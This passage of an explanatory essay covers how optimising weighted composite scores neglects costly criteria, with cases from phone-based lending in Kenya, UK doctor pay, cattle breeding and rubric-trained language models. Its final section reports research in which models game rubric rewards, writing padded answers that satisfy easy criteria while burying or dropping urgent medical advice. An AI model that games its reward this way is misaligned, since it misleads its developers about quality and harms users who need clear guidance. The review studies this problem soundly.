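How far total utility can drop depends on how low each attribute can go. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 on each included attribute and 0 on each omitted one, for a total utility of 14.1. The best possible state has 5 on all four, for a total of 20. The loss is serious but limited, and total utility would still have risen if the system had started from a poor enough state. The theorem's unlimited harm requires an omitted attribute that can become almost unlimitedly bad.

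Omitting a criterion from the score is different from including one that takes a lot of effort to improve. If the university ignores grades, the student with quadratic costs gains 4.5 points on the test and none on grades. The same would happen if grades took less effort to improve than the test, because improving an omitted criterion doesn't raise the score. If the score includes grades and they take more effort, the student still gains 1 point on them, and quadrupling their weight raises that to 2. With constant costs, the student ignores grades in both cases, so the two look alike from outside. They still call for different remedies, because a university can raise a criterion's weight only if it has measured that criterion.

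Leaving a quality out of the score also does less damage when that quality is a by-product of the others. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that all attributes compete for resources, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula allows for tasks where work on one helps with another.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to make the machine leave the omitted attributes unchanged, which they admit is difficult when there are many and some are unknown. The other is to revise the objective regularly so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. This works only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to revise the objective in time.

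### Phone records in Kenya

Many Kenyans borrow money through apps that decide whom to lend to based on how applicants use their phones. This gives applicants a reason to change how they use them, and one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and took $30,000 in a day. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a similar app to measure how people respond. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, and the app recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as the number of calls and texts.

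Each week, the app randomly assigned how each participant would earn money. In some weeks they received a flat payment, so that their normal behavior could be measured. In others they earned a small amount for each instance of one behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Later the app offered them up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners, based on a weighted sum of their behaviors.

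The researchers assumed quadratic costs, so their model resembles the student's, except that participants have no fixed budget and stop when a further change costs more than it pays. Each behavior then moves from its normal level by its weight divided by its cost. The table gives some of the estimated costs and the change each implies for a reward of one cent per action.

| Behavior | Estimated cost factor | Extra actions per week for a one-cent reward |
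|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting a text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The order makes sense, since texts take little effort to send and it is hard to get other people to call. The individual estimates are rough. In a comparison of weeks with and without a reward, for example, paying one cent per text raised the number sent by 24.5 a week, with a standard error of 16.1. But together the results leave little doubt that people did more of whatever earned money.

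Participants did not visibly do less of anything else. Björkegren and colleagues also estimated how rewarding one behavior affected the others. They found that 94.5 percent of these effects were not statistically significant, 3.6 percent were significant and positive, and 1.8 percent were significant and negative. Chance alone would produce about that many significant effects. One of the clearer effects was that rewarding missed incoming calls increased the number of texts, perhaps because people texted their friends to ask for a call. So the experiment supports the claim that easy behaviors respond most to rewards, but not the claim that they crowd out harder ones. Sending more texts takes little time or money, so participants probably didn't have to give up anything to do it.

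The researchers then compared two ways of choosing the weights. A standard method picked the weights that best predicted each characteristic from normal behavior. Their own method also took into account how people would respond. To recognize high earners, the standard rule added 0.63 cents per outgoing call, subtracted 0.40 per text sent and added 0.07 per text received. The adjusted rule kept most of the weight on calls, at 0.54, but reduced the penalty on texts sent to 0.11 and ignored texts received. (It also subtracted 0.12 for each evening text.)

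Some participants saw the exact rule and others knew only what the app was trying to guess. The table shows the typical difference, in dollars, between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics. It combines all the characteristics the researchers tested.

| | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants did not see the rule | 3.78 | 3.71 |
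| Participants saw the rule | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Model's prediction for participants who saw the rule | 7.78 | 4.02 |

Showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent, and the adjusted rule prevented more than half of that increase. The model had predicted a much larger increase in the standard rule's error. For high earners alone, the adjusted rule's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Among participants who did not see the rule, only 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in behavior went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4 percent among those who saw it. People can adjust their effort to the weights only if they know, or can find out, roughly what those weights are.

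The extra texts made the scores less accurate because some people responded more than others. If everyone had responded equally, all scores would have risen by the same amount, and a lender could have subtracted it. The most adept tenth of participants found it at least twice as easy to change their behavior as the least adept tenth did. These differences were largest for the behaviors that were easiest to change on average, so those criteria came to reflect skill at gaming the rule as well as income. That is a reason to give them less weight, even if they are good predictors before people respond to the rule.

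### Points for family doctors

In April 2004, the British health service began to pay family doctors partly according to a composite score. According to *How do individuals' health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply of health care?*, an average practice could earn up to 550 points for clinical care, worth £75 each in the first year and £125 in the second. The score combined more than 150 indicators, such as the share of patients with diabetes whose blood pressure the practice had recorded, and the payments made up 20 to 25 percent of practices' income.

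*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. It compared each indicator with the level predicted from its earlier trend, because care was already improving before the payments began. The table shows the median difference in percentage points.

| Indicators | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
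| All rewarded (83, then 72) | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| All never rewarded (19) | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Simple tasks, rewarded (38, then 28) | +5.8 | +0.6 |
| Simple tasks, never rewarded (9) | +0.3 | −4.3 |
| Treatments, rewarded (15) | +3.8 | +3.2 |
| Treatments, never rewarded (10) | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Doctors responded to the payments, at least in the first year, with no sign then that they were neglecting other care. By the third year, the unrewarded indicators had slipped slightly below their earlier trend. Nearly all of the shortfall was in simple tasks that a doctor can do during any appointment, which may compete most directly with rewarded work for appointment time. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. All 19 unrewarded indicators come from one study, and a trend extended for three years can easily be off by a few points. The scheme also raised doctors'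 incomes by about a quarter, so practices may have been able to pay for extra work instead of taking time from other patients.

Complex tasks, such as screening the eyes of patients with diabetes, improved by a median of 24.3 percentage points in the first year, four times as much as simple tasks, and were still 10.1 points above trend after three years. This goes against the simple prediction that a practice looking for easy points would leave complex tasks until last, since they usually need a separate appointment.

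Part of the explanation may be that practices had more room to improve on them. Across all rewarded indicators, the first-year gain correlated at −0.77 with the level in the year before the payments. When a practice already records blood pressure for nearly everyone, the remaining patients are the ones who rarely come in, and reaching them takes a lot of work. In the model where each further point takes more effort than the last, effort goes where the next point takes the least work. That can be a difficult task that few practices have started rather than an easy one that most have nearly finished. The number of points on offer for each task also matters. The review doesn't compare gains with points or with the effort required, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

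Results that depend on the patient as well as the doctor, such as blood pressure control, rose by only 2.6 points in the first year and were slightly below trend by the third. Practices evidently found it easier to earn points for measuring blood pressure than for lowering it.

Care also changed when the payments stopped. Three years after the health service withdrew them, the median indicator was 12.8 points below its trend, and the seven indicators for complex tasks were 46.1 points below. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* found a similar response among people with serious mental illness, whose weight, cholesterol and alcohol checks changed immediately when the payments ended and again when they returned. Some of these changes may be in the records rather than in the care, because a practice that no longer earns points for a check has less reason to record it.

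## Breeding and biology: when selected traits separate and when they stay together

A cattle breeder improves a herd by choosing which animals become parents, so each round of selection produces the candidates for the next. The animals themselves don't respond to the breeding score, whereas doctors can respond to a new scoring scheme within a year. Breeders have used composite scores for generations, and they keep unusually good records of how their criteria, which they call traits, vary together.

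### The Smith–Hazel index

A breeder can measure an animal's traits, but its offspring inherit only its genes. The part of a trait that an animal passes on is its breeding value, and the share of a trait's variance that comes from differences in breeding value is its heritability, h². According to Lin (1978), Smith worked out an index for choosing plant lines in 1936, and Hazel extended it to animals in 1943. The breeder wants to raise

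H = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₙgₙ

where each g is a breeding value and each a is the economic value of one more unit of that trait. Nobody can observe g directly, so the breeder ranks animals by a weighted sum of their measured traits. The weights b that make this sum correlate most highly with H are

b = P⁻¹Ga

P contains the variances and covariances of the measured traits, and G contains those of the breeding values. For two standardized traits that are uncorrelated as measured, the formula reduces to

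- b₁ = a₁h₁² + a₂c
- b₂ = a₁c + a₂h₂²

where c is the genetic covariance, equal to the correlation between the breeding values (the genetic correlation) times h₁h₂.

The index weights can differ greatly from the economic values. Suppose a breeder values protein yield and fertility equally per standard deviation. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production in the Age of Genomics* (Weller, Gershoni and Ezra, 2022) reports heritabilities of about 0.45 for protein and 0.05 for fertility in Israeli Holstein cows, and a genetic correlation of −0.38. The genetic covariance c is then −0.057, and the index weights are 0.393 on protein and −0.007 on fertility. If the top tenth of animals on this index become parents, protein rises by 0.79 standard deviations in the next generation and fertility falls by 0.10.

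Fertility is the costly criterion here because a cow's own record reveals so little about her genes. To keep fertility from falling, the breeder would have to value it about five times as much as protein, and protein would then rise by only 0.44. (Records from many daughters of the same bull narrow the gap.)

Hazel and Lush (1943), in *The efficiency of three methods of selection*, compared the index with improving one trait at a time and with setting a separate minimum standard for each trait. Hazel (1943) reports in *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes* that the index performed best under their formulas. With an index, unlike with separate standards, strength in one trait can make up for weakness in another.

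### The Bulmer effect

This compensation also affects which genes occur together. Suppose gene A adds one point to the first trait, gene B adds one point to the second, and the alternative versions, a and b, add nothing. The combinations ab, Ab, aB and AB are equally common, with total scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2. Animals scoring 2 leave one and a half times as many offspring as those scoring 1, and animals scoring 0 leave half as many. (*Emerging issues in genomic selection* uses the same arithmetic for two genes that affect a single trait.)

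After selection, weighted by offspring, 12.5 percent of the parents have neither gene, 25 percent have only A, 25 percent have only B, and 37.5 percent have both. Both genes have become more common, but 60 percent of parents with A also have B, compared with 67 percent of parents without A. The genes were independent before selection and now have a correlation of −0.07, because animals without A needed B more.

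In 1971, the geneticist Michael Bulmer worked out the consequences for traits that depend on very many genes. A negative association between genes that affect the same trait reduces that trait's genetic variance. In Manech Tête Rousse dairy sheep, the variance fell by about 13 percent among females, according to *Emerging issues in genomic selection*. When the genes affect different traits in an index, the negative association lowers the genetic correlation between those traits.

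Itoh derived a formula for the change in genetic correlation in *Changes in genetic correlations by index selection* (1991). The table applies it to two equally weighted traits, each with a heritability of 0.5. The correlation between the traits is 0.5, both in their measured values and in their breeding values. The breeder keeps the top tenth of males and the top half of females.

| Animals | Genetic variance of each trait | Genetic covariance | Genetic correlation |
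|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Selected parents | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Their offspring | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Next generation, if selection stops | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| The one after that | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Long-run level, if selection continues | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The fall among the parents is the effect of the cut-off on the sum, weakened because the breeder sees only measured traits. Half of the lost variance and covariance returns in the offspring. Each parent passes on a random half of its genes, so two genes on different chromosomes that were together in a parent have an even chance of separating. If selection stops, the remaining gap halves again in every generation. If it continues, each round of selection creates new compensating combinations about as fast as reproduction breaks up the old ones, and the correlation levels off. (The long-run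 figure assumes that the scores stay normally distributed.)

The correlation falls much less when heritability is low. At a heritability of 0.05 instead of 0.5, one generation of the same selection lowers it only from 0.50 to 0.49. Selecting on just one of the two traits, at the original heritability, lowers it to 0.46, and Itoh proves that single-trait selection can never reverse its sign. If the breeder wants more of one trait and less of the other, the correlation rises, which also makes the breeder's goal harder to reach.

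### Changes that last

Changes in gene frequency remain after selection stops. In the two-gene example, selection raised the frequencies of A and B from 50 to 62.5 percent, and random mating does not change them. *Linkage disequilibrium and genetic variability* points out that Bulmer's result, that the change in variance is temporary, assumes an effectively infinite number of unlinked genes. Under that assumption, each gene has such a small effect that selection hardly changes its frequency.

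With fewer genes, selection can change the correlation permanently. The geneticist Douglas Falconer argued in 1960 that genes improving both traits should spread first. Once every animal has them, they no longer cause differences between animals. More of the remaining variation then comes from genes that help one trait and harm the other, so the genetic correlation falls.

In *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling in plant breeding*, Batista, Gaynor and colleagues (2021) simulated 20 cycles of selection on two traits with an unfavorable genetic correlation of −0.50. In each cycle, 50 of 5,000 plants became parents. Equal-weight index selection made the correlation 17 percent more unfavorable when the breeder's estimates correlated at 0.3 with the true breeding values, and 64 percent more unfavorable when the estimates were nearly perfect. Setting a separate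 minimum standard for each trait changed the correlation by 9 and 29 percent in the same two cases. Both methods improved the plants by almost the same amount when the breeder chose the standards well. The changes in the correlation combine temporary and lasting effects, because selection never stopped.

Evidence from real herds is less consistent. Weller and colleagues looked for Falconer's effect in Israeli cows born over almost 30 years, or about six generations.

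| Pair of traits | Born 1988–1997 | Born 1998–2007 | Born 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein yield and fertility | −0.38 | −0.37 | −0.38 |
| Fat yield and protein yield | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Milk yield and protein yield | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

None of these correlations fell, although in theory the one between fat and protein should have, since both traits had positive weights from 1991. The rise for milk and protein is easier to explain, because the index penalized milk volume between 1991 and 2003 while rewarding protein. But that correlation kept rising after the penalty ended, so the weights can't fully explain it. The statistical method may also have missed part of any temporary fall, since it estimates correlations for the founding animals in each period's pedigree rather than for the cows themselves.

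Faster selection may have larger effects. *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices using predictivity* (Misztal and Gowane, 2025) describes a commercial pig population whose breeders had begun choosing parents by their DNA. Within a few years, the heritability of a growth trait halved, and the trait's correlation with a fitness trait became 50 percent more antagonistic. Misztal and Gowane suspect that the Bulmer effect lowered the heritability. They attribute the change in the correlation mainly to changes in how the pigs divide their nutrients, because they would expect ordinary genetic effects to change it slowly.

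### Traits outside the index

Most of the harm in livestock breeding has involved traits that breeders left out of the score. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) reviewed more than 100 references on chickens, turkeys, pigs and dairy cattle. The table gives some of its comparisons.

| Animals and selection | Outcome | Selected | Comparison |
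|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial meat chickens of 1991, against a 1957 strain | Deaths by 42 days | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| The same chickens | A cartilage defect of the leg bone | 47.5% | 1.2% |
| Chickens bred for high weight, against chickens bred for low weight | Defective eggs | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| Turkeys bred for weight, against an unselected line | Deaths in an outbreak of erysipelas | 11.8% | 1.6% |
| Boars bred for lean growth, against an unselected line | Weak forelegs | 29.5% | 18.4% |
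| Jersey cows bred for milk, against an unselected line | Days from calving to conception | 110 | 99 |

The two chicken strains in the first rows came from different populations, so ancestry may account for some of the gap. Rauw and colleagues found the clearest damage in meat chickens, which breeders had selected intensely and almost entirely for body weight. The evidence was more mixed for pigs and cattle, which breeders had selected less intensely and for more traits. One 16-year experiment with Holsteins, for example, found no significant difference in the trend for days to conception.

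Longer records from American Holsteins show that fertility fell as milk yield rose. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that between 1964 and 2004, annual milk yield rose by 79 percent, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, and cows came to take about 30 days longer to conceive. The University of Minnesota kept an unselected line under the same management as a selected one, and neither milk yield nor fertility changed in the unselected line, which rules out feed and housing as the main causes.

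National evaluations at first covered only milk and fat. Protein and body conformation followed in the late 1970s, but the United States had no genetic evaluation of fertility until 2003. Breeders had believed better management would make up for any genetic decline, according to *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*.

Selection also changed the cows' genomes. Ma and colleagues compared the unselected line with modern cows and found that about 40 percent of the genetic markers had shifted in frequency by at least 10 percentage points. One version of a gene linked to male infertility and to changes in the lining of the womb fell from 99 to 39 percent. But they found no version that selection had eliminated, so breeders still had variation they could use to reverse the decline.

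The genetic trend in fertility turned upward after breeders included fertility in their selection indexes. Israel added it in 2000, and the trend became positive in 2001. In Britain and Ireland, the trend in the interval between calvings reversed in 2004, after similar changes to their indexes. The American trend did not turn upward until 2009. Israeli breeding values for fat and protein kept rising almost linearly, so the recovery did not require breeders to give up much production.

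The genetic correlation between protein and fertility was about −0.38 both before and after Israel changed its index, so fertility could decline and then improve without a change in the correlation. Fertility had declined because it conflicted with production and breeders ignored it, and it improved because they began to reward it.

The improvement was modest. With the 2019 weights, fertility makes up 13.5 percent of the Israeli index and protein 35.8 percent, after accounting for each trait's genetic spread. Standard theory predicts that ten years of selection on this index would raise protein by 1.24 genetic standard deviations and fertility by only 0.04. Among cows born from 2008 to 2016, the actual trends were 1.19 for protein and 0.24 for fertility. Weller and colleagues suggest that fertility did better than predicted because farmers prefer fertile bulls and natural selection favors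 fertile cows.

The Israeli measure of conception, which reflects how often inseminations succeed, fell from 55.6 percent for cows born in 1983 to 46.5 percent for those born in 2018, even though the average breeding value rose by 2.9 points after 2000. Weller and colleagues point to changes in management as a possible reason.

### Differences in resources and differences in priorities

A cow that puts more energy into milk has less left for reproduction, yet biologists often find that animals with more of one costly trait also have more of another. Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained this in 1986 with a simple model. Each animal acquires a total amount of resources, A. It puts a share B into one trait and the rest into the other:

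x₁ = BA and x₂ = (1 − B)A

If A and B vary independently and the average share is one half, the covariance between the traits is

Cov(x₁, x₂) = Var(A)/4 − Var(B) × (average of A²)

Differences in animals' total resources make the covariance positive, and differences in how they divide those resources make it negative, just as differences in efficiency and mix did for the producers described earlier. The table shows the resulting correlation when animals have 10 units of resources on average.

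| Standard deviation of the share | Totals vary widely (standard deviation 3) | Totals vary little (standard deviation 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 percentage points | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.35 | −0.60 |
| 20 percentage points | −0.32 | −0.88 |

The traits compete for resources within every animal in the table, including those in the top row. Similarly, someone who spends more on a house has less to spend on a car, but across a city, people with bigger houses tend to have more expensive cars because incomes differ so much.

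The model also shows how selection can reveal the trade-off. The two traits add up to A, so choosing animals by their equal-weight sum means choosing those with the most resources. Suppose totals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, and shares have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The correlation between the traits is then 0.35 across all animals, but −0.72 among the top tenth, whose totals are all large.

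A positive correlation does not rule out neglect, however. The student with 10 spare hours in the previous section did best by gaining 4 points on the test and 1 in grades. Students with the same costs but different amounts of time would divide it in the same proportions:

| Spare hours | Test gain | Grade gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 22.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 8 | 2 |

These gains lie on a straight line, so they correlate perfectly, even though every student has neglected grades. If the students all had 10 hours but differed in whether test scores or grades were easier for them to raise, the correlation would be negative. A student with the two difficulties swapped would gain 1 point on the test and 4 in grades.

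Dairy cows may have moved from the left column of the resource table toward the right. In a review that Rauw and colleagues cite, data from before 1970 showed little or no association between milk yield and poor reproduction, but reports of one became frequent after 1975, as yields rose. High-yielding cows also draw heavily on their reserves after calving. On a five-point scale of fatness, cows giving more than 12,000 kg of milk lost 0.64 points in early lactation, compared with 0.38 for those giving less than 6,000 kg. Rauw and colleagues expect animals that run short of resources to divert them first from traits outside the breeding goal.

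What a trait indicates can also change. Misztal and Gowane describe how thinness in Holsteins once went with a longer productive life, because fat cows were turning feed into fat instead of milk. When yields rose, cows needed body fat to get through the months when milk production used more energy than they could eat, and thinness became correlated with a shorter productive life.

### Shared causes and joint production

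Two traits can also stay correlated because the same genes raise both. The Irish cattle breeding organization ICBF (2015) gives a genetic correlation of 0.9 between milk yield and protein yield and explains that many of the same genes influence both. If the correlation in Itoh's example starts at 0.9 instead of 0.5, continued selection lowers it only to about 0.87. Most of the genetic differences between animals affect both traits, so selecting on the sum mainly raises the two together.

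This protection depends on why the traits are correlated. Rauw and colleagues distinguish single genes that affect several traits from separate genes that sit close together on a chromosome. Reproduction can eventually separate neighboring genes but not the effects of a single gene. A shared cause also protects only the traits it raises. Milk yield has a genetic correlation of −0.3 with the percentage of fat in the milk, so selecting for volume tends to lower the fat percentage.

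Joint production also protects a criterion, because work on one criterion helps another. Teaching a class basic skills, for example, makes it easier to teach them to reason. Suppose each hour the student spends on test practice also adds a quarter of a point to grades. If every hour brings the same gains as the last, the student still spends all 10 hours on the test, but now gains 2.5 points in grades as well, which is more than the 2 points that the balanced division brought without this benefit.

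In meat chickens, faster growth helps improve feed efficiency because a bird that reaches slaughter weight sooner spends fewer days using feed just to stay alive. Between 1965 and 1996, growth in the flocks that Rauw and colleagues describe rose from 21 to 45 grams a day, while the feed needed for each kilogram of weight gain fell from 2.32 to 1.83 kg. Breeders wanted both improvements, but faster growth did not also produce stronger legs or hearts to support the extra weight.

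## Language models trained on rubrics: what happens to the costly criteria

A breeder selects on the same index once per generation, while a developer can adjust a language model to raise the same score hundreds of times in a few days. Developers have long trained models this way on tasks that a program can check, such as arithmetic or code. For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, many now use a rubric.

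### From a rubric to a reward

One training prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria whose weights add up to 233. An answer earns 10 points for listing concrete warning signs that call for urgent care, 7 for describing whiplash or muscle strain, and 8 for stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the patient has already said.

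Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or unmet in each answer.
3. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and divides by the total available. This is the answer's reward.
4. The training method makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

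The usual method for the last step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the model learns only from differences within the group. Suppose each group has eight answers. If each answer has a 30 percent chance of meeting a criterion, 94 percent of groups contain both answers that meet it and answers that don't. If the chance is 2 percent, only 15 percent of groups do. A model therefore has few groups from which to learn a criterion it rarely meets, whatever the criterion's weight.

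The weighted sum also lets an answer make up for failing some criteria by meeting others. In the car-accident rubric, the criteria about recognizing an emergency are worth 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that missed all of them could still earn 75 percent of the reward.

### Coverage rises and appropriateness falls

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* studies two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on medical prompts from RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics that mostly list 20 to 30 criteria per prompt. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. A model called Doubao-mini judged the answers during training, and the researchers ran each main experiment with three random seeds.

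They then tested the models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, using two scores. "Coverage" is the score on the detailed rubric for each conversation, which resembles the training rubrics. "Appropriateness" is the score on a smaller set of criteria that practicing physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the person, for example by clearly stating an emergency referral.

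With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the smaller model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The three seeds ended with appropriateness scores of 24.3, 28.4 and 25.1. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

The size of the fall depends heavily on the judge.

| Judge of the finished answers | Coverage, before and after | Appropriateness, before and after |
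|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.6 → 32.1 | 54.1 → 26.0 |
| Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge | 38.1 → 55.8 | 78.0 → 69.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | – | 33.7 → 14.4 |

Appropriateness fell according to all three judges, by 28 points according to one and 8 according to another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's marks match physicians' marks slightly less well than physicians' marks match one another, so it is a reasonable judge but not a substitute for a panel of doctors. Two judges also compared pairs of answers without a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66 percent of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 94 percent.

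Training increased the average answer length from 3,000 to 11,700 characters. In one test, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for the case. One was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

Most of the drop in appropriateness came early in training. In a repeat of the experiment with a checkpoint every 50 steps, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first checkpoint and ended at 23.8. If both measures improved at first, as one would expect from the idea of slack, that period was over within 50 steps.

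### Equal pay for unequal work

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the reward favors criteria that are easy to meet, much as test scores favor a student putting spare hours into test practice. The expected reward is the sum of each criterion's share of the total weight times the chance that the model meets it. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care may earn the same reward as a reminder to stay hydrated. The decision requires clinical reasoning that a small model doesn't reliably have, while the reminder requires almost none, so the reminder is the rational target. The paper doesn't claim to prove that training will have this effect.

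The argument explains why scores should rise first on the criteria that are easy to satisfy, but not fully why the answers became worse than before training. The student has only ten hours, so test practice takes time away from coursework. But a model can add a hydration reminder without removing the referral if the answer has room for both. The limit was 8,192 tokens, or word fragments, with a growing deduction above 4,096. The scarce resource is probably the reader's attention. Each extra paragraph makes the important advice harder to find, and the reward hardly reflects that.

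To test the incentive directly, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts in ways that mimic what trained models do, then recorded the change in reward on a 100-point scale. The table also gives the change under two other ways of scoring the same criteria. Conjunctive scoring sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the other method, the judge reads the whole list and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

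| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped | One overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer scores about 6 points higher if it drops its key recommendation and mentions one medical term without discussing it. Adding relevant material that no criterion required raised the reward by 22.7 points, presumably because some of it happened to meet other criteria.

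Grouping removes the credit for naming an item, but it doesn't increase the penalty for deleting the key recommendation. This makes sense if the untrained model's answers already fail most groups, since a failed group can't lose any more credit. At least at the start of training, grouping seems to work by making easy points worthless, without making the harder criterion more valuable.

### The controls

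The researchers then trained new models, changing one thing at a time. The figures below are for the smaller model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, and those for each trained model are averaged over three seeds.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
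| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, moderate penalty for drifting from the original model | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drifting | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

ProRubric, the researchers' own method, rewrites the criteria as two to five broader requirements, each with a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. Removing most of those conditions lowered appropriateness only from 36.8 to 34.5, and giving partial credit for each requirement worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. None of the better rewards scores each small criterion separately and adds up the results.

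Shorter answers were not much better, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. A model that wrote 42 percent less still scored only 27.1.

The researchers say that the drift penalty helps only by stopping the model from learning. That is mostly fair, but the model trained with the strong penalty had about a third of the gain in coverage and about a sixth of the loss in appropriateness seen without the penalty. A developer who cares about both criteria may prefer that result.

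The researchers also trained the model to imitate example answers from RubricHub, a collection that had kept the best of six answers to each prompt by rubric score. This raised appropriateness to 66.3 and HealthBench coverage by about as much as ProRubric did. Choosing the best of six answers is mild selection, whereas 300 steps of training on a rubric is strong optimization, so the result fits the idea that pushing the score hard causes the damage. It isn't a clean test, since the example answers came from elsewhere and may simply have been better than anything the small model could write.

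### Why new weights made no difference

The result for new weights fits least well with the idea that weights start to matter under optimization. The researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria, which made up 13.5 percent of the total, gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria, and gave a small negative weight to criteria that rewarded needless tests. If all criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have gone from about 14 to 38 percent of the available points. Appropriateness was 26.0 before the change and 25.3 after it, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

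One possible reason is that the criterion takes more than three times as much effort to meet, as the student's grades did, so tripling its weight isn't enough. Another is that all eight answers miss the criterion, or all eight meet it, in which case its weight has no effect on training.

The training judge may also have already been marking the critical criteria as met. In the trained model's answers, Doubao-lite passed about 45 percent of the physician criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed, up from 27.5 percent before training. If the training judge passed criteria as readily, a referral buried in the middle of a long answer earned full marks. Tripling the weight of the referral criterion would then triple the reward for a buried referral without giving the model any incentive to move it to the top.

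A criterion's real weight may differ from its written weight. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's "reward gain" as the difference between the judge's average score for answers that meet it and for answers that don't. The real weight is the written weight times this gain, so a critical criterion with a tripled weight and a gain of 0.25 counts only as much as an ordinary criterion with a gain of 0.75. When a judge based on the small model Mistral-7B marked criteria as met or unmet, gains averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.37.

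Fan and colleagues tried to correct for this by using the true answers to give every criterion the same gain, but the share of groups that the judge ranked perfectly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent. This happened partly because scaling up a criterion with a small gain also scales up the judge's errors on it.

The experiment tested one set of new weights on one small model, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't report whether scores on the critical criteria rose. It doesn't refute the mathematics of the earlier sections, in which the right weights can change the outcome a great deal. But it suggests that a developer can't count on weights to fix a rubric if the judge is too lenient or the rubric omits what went wrong.

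*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) had more success with weights that change during training. It repeatedly moves weight toward the kinds of criteria the model currently fails, and rewrites vague criteria. Without either kind of change, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 3.2 points lower on a hard set of medical conversations and 4.4 points lower on questions about dental X-rays. A model retrained from the start with the final rubric scored 9.0 on the medical conversations, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary training on a fixed rubric. The best weights may therefore depend on what the model still gets wrong, although each result comes from a single training run.

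### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

Training on a weighted sum had quite different effects in other areas. For this comparison, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* defined appropriateness as the average of four general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

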